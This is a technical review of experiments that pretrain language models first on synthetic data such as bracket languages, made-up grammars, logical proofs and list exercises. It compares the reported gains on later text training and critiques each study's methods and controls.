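In *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, Chiang and Lee (2020) used a transformer, RoBERTa-base, and retrained all of its roughly 110 million weights. The model learns by predicting hidden tokens from the context on both sides. After the first phase, they trained it directly on the tasks in GLUE, a set of English tests that covers paraphrase, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Models averaged 0.54 with no first phase, 0.66 after nested pairs, 0.67 after Kannada (a language of southern India) and 0.72 after English.

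Java had been the best non-linguistic source for the LSTMs, but here it scored 0.56 on GLUE, below random words (0.58 to 0.59). The two studies differ in network, training objective and test, so the reversal has no single explanation. Each GLUE score also comes from one random seed.

The result depended partly on the number of different symbols. With 5,000 symbols, the nested language still gave 0.66. With 50 it gave 0.54, no better than skipping the first phase, and nearly all of the roughly 30,000 embeddings later used for English had received no useful training. When Chiang and Lee copied the 50 trained embeddings into the unused places, the score recovered to 0.62. A poor result from a language with few symbols may therefore reflect its vocabulary rather than its structure, although the same fix did not work for models trained on amino acid sequences.

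In their next study, *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), Chiang and Lee used a smaller model, three seeds for each task and six of the GLUE tasks. Compared with no first phase, the average score rose by 20.5 points after English, 14.7 after Kannada, 14.5 after crossing pairs and 12.0 after nested pairs. Allowing crossing pairs to be further apart increased the gain, from 7.2 points with a limit of 2 positions to 13.5 with a limit of 6. The gain also increased with block size in a language without pairs, built from scrambled blocks of consecutive integers, from 4.7 points with blocks of 4 to 12.4 with blocks of 64. These results fit a much later finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues, who trace the benefits of pre-pretraining to better retrieval from far back in a text, with no consistent link to grammar.

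The averages depend heavily on one task, STS-B, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. It accounts for 58.5 of the 87.2 points that crossing pairs added across the six tasks. Over the other five, the average gain is 5.7 points for crossing pairs, 5.8 for nested pairs and 11.5 for English. STS-B suits these languages unusually well because each pair is one integer written twice, so the model practises spotting repeated tokens, and similar sentences tend to share words.

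Chiang and Lee also tested whether the models relied on shared words. One GLUE task gives a question and a sentence and asks whether the sentence contains the answer. They replaced the sentence with a copy of the question, so the correct response was always no. The model trained on nested pairs fell from 79% correct to 1%, the Kannada model from 77% to 9%, and the English model from 85% to 65%. A model with no pretraining scored 0.1%, so training on nested pairs didn't cause the reliance on shared words. That training raised the score on the original task but didn't remove the reliance.

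In a further test, Chiang and Lee kept the transformer layers but replaced the embeddings with random ones before the English tasks, and the whole gain disappeared. Some later studies of pre-pretraining also discard the embeddings but still report gains, probably because their models then see millions of tokens of text, enough to learn new embeddings. Chiang and Lee's models had only the examples in each task to learn from.

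### Copying and the scale of the weights

A gain after training on brackets does not by itself show that a model learned anything about structure. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) removed almost all structure from the pretraining documents. They made up 5,000 three-letter words and drew each word of a document from them independently. They trained T5-small, a transformer that reads one text and writes another, on 100,000 exercises with these documents, such as copying out the sentence that contained a keyword. They then trained it to summarize using 10,000 news articles.

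Krishna and colleagues scored the summaries by ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human summary. The news score was 9.9 without pretraining, 35.2 after the nonsense exercises and 39.4 for the standard T5, which was pretrained on web text. The same exercises on Wikipedia documents gave 34.1, so real words did not improve the score. On average, the nonsense exercises achieved 95% of the standard model's gain on news and basketball reports, but 37% on two benchmarks with shorter summaries, one of news and one of film reviews.

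The researchers concluded that much of the benefit of pretraining may come from a better initialization rather than from knowledge. For news, their controls suggest more specifically that the exercises taught the model to copy. After an exercise in which the model had to write out a document and fill in a missing passage, its news score was 34.5. When it only had to write the missing passage, with nothing to copy, it scored 10.2, close to its score with no first phase. An older kind of network with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 without a first phase, and nonsense exercises did not improve its score.

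Copying does not explain every result. In another exercise, the model received the first half of a random document and had to write the second half, which was unrelated. This exercise offered almost nothing to learn and did not help with news, but it raised the score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7, which looks more like an effect of initialization.

To measure that effect, Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, fine-tuned T5-small on six tasks: summarization, reading comprehension, two tasks that convert requests into logical forms, translation between programming languages, and predicting the reactants in a chemical reaction. For each initialization, they calculated what share it achieved of the standard T5's gain from pretraining on web text.

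| Starting point | Average share of the gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps on Wikipedia | 77% |
| LIME, exercises in substituting symbols into rules | 67% |
| Set, deleting repeated tokens (`a a c b a b` → `a c b`) | 65% |
| Brackets that nest | 49% |
| Nonsense summaries from Krishna and colleagues | 47% |
| Copying the input unchanged | 46% |
| New random weights with the Set model's means and spreads | 39% |
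| Default weights with one value lowered | 21% |

To obtain the 39% figure, Wu and colleagues trained a model on Set and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix. They then replaced the weights with random values drawn to match those two statistics. This destroyed any algorithm the model had learned, because an algorithm depends on how the weights are arranged. The new model still achieved three-fifths of the Set model's average gain. On one of the logical-form tasks, a model initialized with random weights matching the copying model's statistics scored 67.8%, compared with 68.6% for the copying model itself and 38.6% for the default initialization.

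Most of the remaining effect came from the layer-norm weights that scale the input to attention. These weights start at 1 in T5, and training on the procedural tasks lowered most of them to below 0.4. Setting them to 0.2 at the start, without the first training phase, raised the summarization score from 18.9 to 28.2. The weights scale both vectors that attention compares, so a value of 0.2 makes the comparison scores 25 times smaller and spreads attention more evenly at the beginning of training.

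These results show that a first phase can correct a poor default initialization, which matters most when little further training follows, as with these six tasks, which had between 2,700 and 87,000 training examples. Because such an effect might well fade over a long run on text, Yamaguchi and colleagues later extended training to 100 billion tokens. The statistics did not account for 26 of Set's 65 points, so the weights probably carried some learned computation as well, although Wu and colleagues note that a better initialization might explain more of the gain.

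Wu and colleagues found that 10,000 steps of pretraining on Wikipedia worked better than 10,000 steps on Set or 30,000 steps on LIME. Text was better than procedural data even for the programming and chemistry tasks. They saw no sign that procedural data saved computation.

### Nested and crossing brackets

Linguists care whether brackets should nest because some theories treat recursion, embedding a phrase inside another of the same kind, as the core of the human capacity for language. The 2020 LSTM study had found no difference between nested and unnested brackets, but Ri and Tsuruoka suspected that its notation was the reason. The study used the same integer to open and close a pair, so a second 5 could either close the first or open a new pair. The notation also differed from natural language, where words that depend on each other are usually different, such as "I" and "am". Ri and Tsuruoka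 compared it with a notation that has separate opening and closing tokens, using small frozen networks and English sentences.

| Network and notation | Nested | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, same token | 203.8 | 232.9 |
| Transformer, same token | 212.4 | 191.9 |
| LSTM, separate tokens | 175.7 | 187.2 |
| Transformer, separate tokens | 160.6 | 175.7 |

Each figure is a perplexity averaged over nine models. With the original notation, whether nesting or crossing pairs gave better results depended on the network, and the LSTM's scores after pretraining on crossing pairs varied by about 30 points between runs. With separate tokens, nesting gave better results in both networks. Nesting also gave better results when the researchers trained models to fill in hidden tokens and then used them to parse English.

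Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (*Injecting structural hints*, 2023) found the opposite. They trained GPT-2-small, a transformer, on brackets with separate opening and closing tokens, and then trained all its weights on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three languages, crossing brackets led to the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, random blocks of ten tokens written twice, and random tokens. When 1% of the brackets in a nested corpus broke the nesting, perplexity improved by 5 points on average, and when 10% did, it improved by 9.

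A difference in the generators may explain part of the conflict. Ri and Tsuruoka's nested generator closes a bracket immediately after opening it at least 60% of the time. Their crossing generator places brackets at random, so only about 10% of the pairs in a 20-token sentence are adjacent. Their comparison therefore changed the distance between paired brackets as well as the nesting. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky gave both languages the same distribution of distances, which makes their comparison a better test of the effect of nesting. But the studies also differed in network size and in whether the researchers froze the network, and these differences could also explain the conflict.

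The 2023 study ranks the languages but doesn't show that any of them is worth using, because it lacks a baseline model trained on Wikipedia from random weights. Its controls were random tokens, repeated blocks and a GPT-2 already trained on text. The bracket phase also used 1.3 billion tokens (5,000 steps of 512 sequences with 512 tokens each), while the English phase that followed used only about 200 million, counting both passes over the data. Hu and colleagues (2025) reduced the share of brackets to about 5% and included the missing baseline.

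Neither ranking has held up consistently. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, trained models in six European languages with three seeds per setting. k-Dyck usually beat k-Shuffle Dyck with one tokenizer, but there was no clear pattern with another. They had expected crossing brackets to help most in languages whose sentences contain many crossing dependencies, but found no stable positive correlation. The early studies agree that paired tokens beat random ones, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for either answer about nesting.

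### Meta-learning: a distilled prior or a counter?

All of these studies trained models on one source and then observed what transferred. McCoy and Griffiths (preprint 2023, *Nature Communications* 2025) instead used meta-learning to search directly for good starting weights. They began with a Bayesian prior that builds grammars from a set of basic operations and gives higher probability to grammars that use fewer of them. They then meta-trained an LSTM for 25,000 episodes, training a copy of it in each episode on a language drawn from this prior.

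McCoy and Griffiths trained a network that scored close to a purely Bayesian learner on formal languages. After training on English, it handled recursion and priming (the influence of earlier material on what follows) better than a standard network. They concluded that they had distilled a Bayesian prior into the network's weights.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz reply in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that the network had acquired mechanisms such as counters. If the network absorbs the designer's prior, episodes that favour complicated grammars should make it worse at learning simple languages. Episodes drawn from a single language should leave it unable to learn any other, because the prior would give every other language a probability of zero. If the network acquires mechanisms instead, one language should be enough, provided that the language requires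 a useful mechanism and the network can build it.

To test the first prediction, Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 formal languages with a wide range of description lengths and varied how often simple and complicated ones appeared. Good results did not require favouring simple languages. They then meta-trained networks on one language at a time, such as aⁿbⁿ, and found that a single well-chosen language could help as much as all 5,000. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the LSTM with a GRU, a similar recurrent network that does not develop counters in the same way.

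The first result is weaker than it sounds, since grammars have no maximum complexity and the "complex" setting favoured grammars of medium complexity. The single-language result is harder to reconcile with a distilled prior. The training arguably involved more than one language, because the researchers reassigned the symbols in each episode and tested each copy of the model on longer strings than it had trained on. This surely encouraged generalization. But a prior over relabelled versions of aⁿbⁿ still excludes languages with a different structure, so a model with that prior should have failed on them.

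Well and colleagues tested one of McCoy and Griffiths' published networks, and their results are also consistent with a counter. After training on ten strings of aⁿbⁿ with n no higher than 4, the network correctly predicted the end of strings up to n = 51, which would be unlikely without some counting mechanism. After training on 100,000 strings with n up to 37, it was correct only up to n = 45, and beyond that it predicted the end too early, by a growing margin. The network apparently had a counter before it was trained on the language, and the extra examples did not make the counter exact.

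The original evaluation could not detect this failure, because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. The network scored perfectly on aⁿbⁿ after 1,000 examples, many of which were the same strings. In one supposedly difficult language, "a" and "aa" make up nearly 96% of a million test strings. Both were in the training data, so a network could do well by memorizing them.

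The evidence fits a bias towards rules that involve counting, but it contradicts the stronger claim that the network's preferences match the probabilities its designer chose. Making short grammars twice as likely in a generator does not guarantee that the trained network will treat them as twice as likely. Well and colleagues tested only formal languages, and a counter does not obviously explain why the network became better at priming in English.

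## Experiments with bracket languages, grammars and logical derivations

In 2025, Hu and colleagues included a model trained only on text as a baseline, which most of the early studies had not done. Two other groups built their own data generators in 2026, one based on a linguistic theory and the other on formal logic.

### Brackets before web text

Hu and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a transformer with 160 million weights, for 10,000 steps (about 665 million tokens) on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Before this, they trained each model on one of four formal languages (1-Dyck, k-Dyck, k-Shuffle Dyck or the copy language ww) or one of three controls (random binary strings, random integers, or C4 pages that the main phase did not use). The controls ran for 500 steps. For each formal language, they tried four training lengths between 500 and 4,000 steps, and the table gives the results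 for the best one.

| First phase | Loss on C4 | Text steps saved per step | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.15 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.57 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| Unused C4 text | 3.754 | 6.65 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 3.01 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| None | 3.780 | – | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| ww | 3.792 | −0.25 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | −5.97 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
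| Random binary | 3.810 | −6.60 | 71.2% | 3.416 |

k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss by 0.039 nats, which takes perplexity from 43.8 to 42.1. The gain was small but broad: the model beat the baseline on 99.8% of the test documents.

k-Shuffle Dyck and k-Dyck practically tie. Their losses differ by 0.002 nats, while the reported spread within each condition is about 0.015, and k-Shuffle Dyck is significantly better only on verbatim retrieval. That is awkward for the expressivity hypothesis, which favours k-Shuffle Dyck because C-RASP can define it. In a first draft Hu and colleagues presented their results as support for the whole hypothesis. In the published version they claim only "modest support" for the part about C-RASP.

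The third column is the marginal rate of substitution. Training on k-Shuffle Dyck for 500 steps saved almost 3,600 steps of text, a rate of 7.15. k-Dyck saved as many but took 1,000 steps, so its rate is half as high.

In the row for unused text, each extra step of text saved 6.65 steps, though it should have saved about one. Hu and colleagues point out that this control warms up the learning rate twice, but they don't explain the size of the effect. Converting losses into steps also magnifies small differences, because the loss falls so slowly late in training that a gap of 0.026 nats corresponds to more than 3,000 steps. A rate far above 1 therefore does not by itself show that a step on brackets helps more than a step on text. It is fairer to compare the losses, 3.741 and 3.754, which differ by about as much as the spread within each condition.

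For the three bracket languages, the final loss on text fell and then rose as the first phase of training, on brackets, got longer. The loss was lowest at 1,000 steps for k-Dyck and at 500 for k-Shuffle Dyck. Since 500 steps was the shortest phase that Hu and colleagues tried, the best length for k-Shuffle Dyck may be shorter still. The learning rate slightly complicates this result because it peaks only after 1,000 steps, so longer phases make larger updates to the weights as well as more of them.

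Pretraining on the copy language didn't lower the loss at any length. At the best length, the loss was slightly above the baseline's, by less than the spread within each condition. But the same models did clearly better than the baseline on retrieval, and about as well as the k-Dyck models. Practice in copying seems to have taught them to copy, as it did in Krishna and colleagues' summarization experiments, without making them better at predicting web pages in general.

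All four languages raised the BLiMP score a little, and unused text did not. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to represent hierarchy. Scores by sentence type give this mixed support. After k-Shuffle Dyck, the largest gain was on words like "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context (from 51.7% for the baseline to 58.3%), followed by irregular word forms such as "broken" (from 87.9% to 92.1%). The score fell from 70.5% to 68.9% on sentences where a question word belongs to a gap further on, which seem closest to matching distant brackets. These differences may be partly noise, since the baseline's overall score has a spread of 1.1 points, more than the average gain.

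A model might also benefit from local statistics of the bracket corpus, such as which symbols tend to follow each other. To check this, Hu and colleagues counted how often single symbols, pairs and runs of three occur in k-Shuffle Dyck, and generated an imitation corpus from each set of counts. In the imitation based on runs of three, each symbol depends only on the previous two. Any three neighbouring symbols therefore look authentic, but a bracket may be closed that was never opened. All the imitations worked less well than the real language, so the long-distance rule for matching brackets contributes something. Results improved steadily from single symbols to runs of three, so local statistics probably contribute too.

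### The 33% saving

Hu and colleagues then moved to Pythia-1B, with a billion weights, and trained it for 25,000 steps, or 1.63 billion tokens of C4. After 500 steps of k-Shuffle Dyck, the model needed only 1.10 billion tokens to reach the loss at which the baseline finished:

saving = 1 − 1.10 / 1.63 ≈ 33%

The bracket phase used about 0.03 billion tokens and saved about 0.53 billion tokens of text. Hu and colleagues give the substitution rate as 17.3, meaning that each bracket token replaced about 17 text tokens on average. This rate would not hold for ever longer bracket phases, because the smaller models got worse once the phase went past its best length. The 33% figure describes the time taken to reach a target, and the difference in perplexity is only about 2% when both models finish training.

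Hu and colleagues ran each condition of the billion-weight experiment only once, so they could not tell how much of the 33% saving was due to chance. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-1B on half as much C4 text with three random seeds. k-Shuffle Dyck saved 29% on average, with a spread of 7 points. The original figure is well within that range.

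### A grammar with markers

Mita and colleagues wanted a better language than k-Shuffle Dyck. They object that a closing bracket often has several possible partners, as in `( [ ( ] ) )`, and the string contains no clue about which is correct. Natural languages provide such clues. For example, a verb agrees with its subject in number, and a word like "that" marks the start of a new clause.

The objection to k-Shuffle Dyck should be that it gives a model no practice in finding one particular earlier item. The ambiguity does not make the language harder to predict, because a running count of open brackets of each type is enough for that.

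Their alternative, MP-Struct, borrows from the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's attempt to reduce grammar to a few operations. The generator builds each clause in four steps:

1. **Merge.** It combines a verb with an object and then with a subject, which gives a nested phrase.
2. **Agree.** It makes the subject singular or plural and copies that choice onto a separate element that carries the tense.
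3. **Move.** It moves the subject towards the front and leaves a marker, called a trace, in the old position. With probability 0.2 it also moves a phrase to the very front, as English does in questions ("What did she see?").
4. **Write out.** It turns the resulting tree into a string of brackets, category labels, features and traces, and leaves out the words.

MP-Struct Core, a stripped-down version of MP-Struct, replaces the linguistic labels with abstract symbols. In `[0 H_C (4 )4 ]0`, the square brackets enclose a level of the clause, the parentheses are the two ends of a dependency, and `H_C` is a marker that always appears at the clause level. Such markers are meant to narrow down where the other end of a dependency can be.

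| First phase (500 steps) | BLiMP | Text steps saved per step | Saving in total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | – | – |
| Random tokens | 76.1% | no gain | no gain |
| 1-Dyck | 75.9% | no gain | no gain |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 76.4% | 15.6 ± 3.3 | 29% ± 6.8 |
| MP-Struct | 75.5% | 15.3 ± 2.9 | 29% ± 5.7 |
| MP-Struct Core | 76.4% | 16.2 ± 3.0 | 31% ± 5.5 |

In one run, for example, the baseline reached a loss of 3.633 after 25,000 steps on text, and the MP-Struct model reached the same loss after about 15,755. Its 500 steps on MP-Struct therefore saved about 9,245 steps on text, or 18.5 for each MP-Struct step. Counting both kinds of steps, it needed about 35% fewer than the baseline.

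Mita and colleagues conclude that MP-Struct Core outperforms k-Shuffle Dyck, but a lead of 2 points is too small to support that conclusion with three seeds and spreads of 5 to 7 points. It is safer to conclude that all three languages work about equally well. The full grammar, which includes agreement and movement, left the BLiMP score slightly below the baseline's, so it didn't teach the model the grammar that BLiMP tests. The study also has no control with a first phase of ordinary text. In Hu and colleagues' smaller experiment, such a control saved nearly as many steps as brackets did, so part of the 29% saving may come from having a first phase, whatever its content.

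The evidence for the signposts is that MP-Struct Core ended with a lower loss than a random mixture of the same bracket types. But MP-Struct Core arranges the brackets in a fixed order as well as adding signposts, so the signposts may not account for the whole difference. Mita and colleagues also acknowledge that the signposts enlarge the vocabulary and may change how predictable the strings are.

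They also use MP-Struct Core as an argument against the expressivity hypothesis, because it is useful for pretraining even though C-RASP cannot define it. C-RASP cannot define it because a signpost must stand directly before its bracket, and a C-RASP condition cannot refer to two positions at once. This obstacle is much milder than the one that excludes k-Dyck. In the published algorithm, the generator writes one clause of limited shape after another, so a finite-state automaton could check its output by keeping track of only the current clause. A transformer that knows the positions of its tokens should easily look one token back. The example therefore confirms that a useful language can lie outside C-RASP, as k-Dyck had already suggested, but it reveals little about languages that are hard for transformers to learn.

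The grammars differed most clearly in a test with "impossible" languages. Mita and colleagues altered English in three ways that no human language allows and compared the loss on each version with the loss on normal English. After pretraining on k-Shuffle Dyck, a model had about the same loss on English with the words of each sentence reversed as on normal English. After MP-Struct, the loss on reversed English was clearly higher. This makes sense because a bracket string read backwards, with opening and closing symbols swapped, is another valid bracket string, whereas movement in MP-Struct always goes to the left. The other two alterations, scrambling words within a short window and placing a marker four words after its verb, showed no clear difference between the models. A generator can therefore give a model a preference for one direction, though in this experiment the preference didn't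 come with a larger saving.

### Logical derivations

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, argue that brackets and sorting exercises cover too little of what language requires. A logical proof requires tracking variables, linking "all" and "some" to the things they range over, and carrying statements across many steps. Their generator uses 247 rules of inference. It starts from a goal, picks a rule that would yield it, replaces the goal with that rule's premises, and continues backwards for up to ten steps. The result, read forwards, is a valid proof.

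One proof from the training data has two premises. The first is L ∧ (¬B ∨ C), which means that L is true and that B is false or C is true. The second is A. The goal is to derive A ∧ (B → C), which means that A is true and B implies C.

| Step | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (L ∧ ¬B) ∨ (L ∧ C) | multiplies out the first premise |
| 2 | L ∧ (¬B ∨ C) | undoes step 1 |
| 3 | (L ∧ ¬B) ∨ (L ∧ C) | multiplies out again |
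| 4 | ((L ∧ ¬B) ∨ L) ∧ ((L ∧ ¬B) ∨ C) | multiplies out step 3 |
| 5 | (L ∧ ¬B) ∨ (L ∧ C) | undoes step 4 |
| 6 | L ∧ (¬B ∨ C) | undoes step 3 |
| 7 | ¬B ∨ C | drops L |
| 8 | B → C | rewrites "not B or C" as "if B then C" |
| 9 | (B → C) ∧ A | adds the second premise |
| 10 | A ∧ (B → C) | swaps the order |

The proof yields ten exercises. In each, the model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and has to write the next step. The loss covers only that step. The generator also makes five copies of every proof with different letters, so that a model can't rely on memorized symbols.

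The first six steps only lead back to the starting point, so the last four would have been enough. The generator favours rules it has seldom used rather than steps that keep the proof short. Logic determines which next steps are valid but not which of them the generator chose, so a model that predicts these proofs well has learned something about how the generator chooses steps, as well as the rules.

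Cheng and colleagues trained transformers with 254 million weights, first on about 2.6 billion tokens of proofs and then on more than 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared these with a baseline and with models whose first phase, of similar size, was either a mix of k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck or a mix of three algorithmic exercises on lists. Their text phase was over 60 times as long as the one in Hu and colleagues' billion-weight run.

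| First phase | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| List exercises | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |

Training on logic or brackets lowered perplexity by 1%, which is about 0.01 nats of loss, and all four models scored similarly on BLiMP. The logic model clearly beat the others only on the 17 tasks, which test simple skills such as turning "run" into "running", putting a letter in upper case, or working out who received a basket. It also reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline.

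That last figure is hard to interpret because the baseline finished at 77.3%. If it ever reached 80%, it must have fallen afterwards, so the 36 billion would depend on where a fluctuating curve happened to peak.

The tasks are a bigger problem. Of the 17, one consists of a single question ("Some text here. X = 5. More text. What is X?"), two have six questions each, and five have twenty. If every task counts equally in the average, the single question is worth 5.9 points, compared with a lead of 7.1 points over the bracket model. Cheng and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks from 130 by keeping those on which at least one pre-pretraining condition reached 80%. Taken literally, this rule would drop a task that only the baseline had learned.

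The comparison with brackets is also hard to interpret, partly because the sequences differed in length. The proofs could run to 2,048 tokens, as the text sequences later did, but the bracket strings were limited to 128. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the benefit of pre-pretraining to better retrieval over long distances, so the logic model might have done better because of its longer sequences rather than their logical content. The bracket phase also ran for 80,000 steps and 2.6 billion tokens, about 80 times the amount that worked best for Hu and colleagues, who found that longer phases were harmful.

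### Compressibility

By "compressibility", Cheng and colleagues mean how much accuracy a finished model keeps when they set part of its weights to zero. It is a property of the trained network and has nothing to do with how well gzip shrinks the training data. They chose which weights to remove with a method called Wanda, which gives every weight a score:

score = |weight| × size of the input that it multiplies

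The size of an input is its L2 norm, or overall strength, across a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 2 scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 30 scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. The method would remove the first weight, although it is larger, because it contributes less to the result. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, and Cheng and colleagues removed up to 40%.

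| First phase | Accuracy with all weights | Relative drop at 40% sparsity | Accuracy at 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% | 14.4% | about 75% |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 22.0% | about 63% |
| None | 77.3% | 24.7% | about 58% |
| List exercises | 76.8% | 31.6% | about 53% |

With about a third of its weights set to zero, the logic model was still as accurate as the intact baseline, but it had started 10 points ahead, so it could lose 10 points and still match the baseline. The relative drops in accuracy are better evidence of robustness. They also favour the logic model, and its perplexity rose least under pruning. The model trained on list exercises was more fragile than the baseline, so pre-pretraining does not always make a model more robust. However, all the accuracies come from the same 17 tasks, each with very few questions. Cheng and colleagues did not measure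 memory or speed, so whether zeroing the weights has practical benefits is still unknown.

### Small models, short runs and few starting points

| Study | Weights | Text tokens per weight | Runs per condition | Control with a first phase of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, main experiment | 160 million | 4 | several | yes |
| Hu and colleagues, larger model | 1 billion | 1.6 | one | yes |
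| Mita and colleagues | 1 billion | 0.8 | three | no |
| Cheng and colleagues | 254 million | 430 | one | no |

These experiments compare generators well because they test them under identical conditions. They show that the content of the first phase matters, since random strings hurt or did nothing where brackets helped. They are much weaker evidence that the first phase would help a model people would actually use. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat 33 tokens per weight as more than the compute-optimal amount, but both billion-weight experiments stopped at fewer than 2. A model that has seen so little text is still learning fast, which is when a head start helps most.

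Only Cheng and colleagues trained for long, and their perplexity improved by 1%, compared with almost 4% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment. These figures are consistent with a benefit that fades over longer training, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that it does. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition once, so they can't say how often a different seed would have changed the ranking of their models. They did repeat the first 10 billion tokens with three seeds, but used those runs to compare internal representations, not skills.

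Yamaguchi and colleagues raise two further doubts about the earlier work. Hu and colleagues and Mita and colleagues updated the weights after every 32 sequences, which makes training noisy and a lucky start more likely. They also used only web text, while current models train on mixtures with code and mathematics, which already contain plenty of nesting. Riazhskykh and colleagues gave models in six European languages the same 500 steps of training on brackets and found that it doesn't always help.

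The three studies also do not settle whether the models learned an algorithm in the first phase or just ended it with better-scaled weights. None of them repeated the control of Wu and colleagues, in which random weights with matching statistics recovered three-fifths of the benefit. Training first on random strings did harm, so not every first phase leaves the weights in a good state, but better-scaled weights could still explain part of the advantage of brackets and proofs.

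## Experiments with algorithmic tasks and cellular automata

The researchers who designed bracket languages, clause skeletons and proofs hoped these data would share some property with natural language. Others have looked for data that require a model to compute something, whether or not the data resemble sentences. Jiang and colleagues (ICML 2026) use short exercises such as sorting a list. Lee and colleagues use cellular automata, and a group in Shanghai uses the output of untrained neural networks.

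### Exercises on lists

Each exercise consists of an input and an answer, and the lists draw on 100 symbols.

| Task | What the model has to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IDENTITY | the same list | `1 2 3` → `1 2 3` |
| SET | the list without repeats | `1 2 2` → `1 2` |
| SORT | the list in ascending order | `3 1 2` → `1 2 3` |
| REVERSE | the list backwards | `1 2 3` → `3 2 1` |
| UNION | two lists joined, without repeats | `1 2` and `2 3` → `1 2 3` |
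| DELETE | the list without one given symbol | `1 2 3` and `2` → `1 3` |
| STACK | what remains on a stack, top first | `1 2 3 P` → `2 1` |
| Rule 110 | the next row of a cellular automaton | `0 0 0 1 0` → `0 0 1 1 0` |

In STACK, `P` removes the item added last. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 unless it and its two neighbours form the pattern 111, 100 or 000. The third cell in the example becomes 1 because its pattern is 001. This simple rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable first row.

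To find out what a model learns from these exercises, Jiang and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer transformer on one exercise or bracket language, then on a test task for 10,000 steps. In the retrieval task, the input is 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers, and the model has to output the matching value. The table shows average accuracy over ten seeds.

| First phase | Retrieval | Addition | Sorting |
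|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 82.7% |
| 4-Dyck | 98.3% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| 8-Dyck | 93.6% | 53.4% | 98.7% |
| 16-Dyck | 96.9% | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| 16-Shuffle Dyck | 18.6% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| SET | 18.9% | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| REVERSE | 33.3% | 46.1% | 16.7% |
| Rule 110 | 10.5% | 69.6% | 76.9% |

The jump in retrieval from 11% to 98% depends on the order of the brackets. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each training sequence, accuracy fell back to 10%. This makes sense because closing a bracket in k-Dyck means finding one particular earlier bracket and checking its type. k-Shuffle Dyck hardly helped, which fits this explanation, since it requires only running counts. The explanation doesn't fit the results of Hu and colleagues, whose larger models retrieved word lists best after k-Shuffle Dyck. Perhaps a larger model learns more from k-Shuffle Dyck than it strictly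 needs.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that each kind of data improves specific skills, but the results in their table are less consistent. Going from 4 to 8 bracket types raises sorting from 56% to 99%, and going from 8 to 16 raises addition from 53% to 88%, though the languages differ only in their number of symbols. A first phase can also make a skill much worse, as REVERSE does with sorting. The first phase could last up to a million steps, a hundred times as long as training on the test task. The experiment shows that a skill can carry over to a new task, but not that this is an efficient way to teach it.

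### From exercises to text, code and mathematics

For their larger experiments, Jiang and colleagues chose SET, SORT and UNION, which had worked best on small collections of text and code. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million weights, and measured how much of the main corpus they could leave out without worsening the final loss.

| Main corpus | Tokens for the baseline | Procedural tokens | Share of the corpus still needed |
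|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 655 million | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (code with comments) | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math (worked problems) | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

On C4, 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced about 295 million tokens of text, or 140 for each procedural token. The ratio is smaller in training steps, because a step on C4 covers 65,536 tokens and a step on the exercises covers between about 1,000 and 8,000, depending on the length of the lists. The procedural phase therefore took between 256 and 2,050 steps and saved 4,500 steps on C4, or 2 to 18 for each procedural step. The ratios of 7 and 17 that Hu and colleagues report for k-Shuffle Dyck are both in that range.

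There are other reasons to be cautious about Jiang and colleagues' results. They compare their models only with one that skips the first phase, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment a first phase of ordinary text did almost as well as brackets. Jiang and colleagues also searched over list lengths and durations for the exercises, settings that the baseline does not have. Finally, their C4 runs begin at the full learning rate instead of increasing it gradually, as is usual. Random weights probably tolerate this less well than weights that have already had some training, so part of the saving may come from the high initial learning rate setting the baseline back.

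The gains did persist in larger models. The table compares the baseline with a model first trained on UNION.

| Weights | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on CodeParrot | BLiMP after C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 40.3 → 39.0 | 4.97 → 4.62 | 71.5% → 72.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 28.8 → 27.3 | 3.45 → 3.36 | 73.2% → 75.5% |

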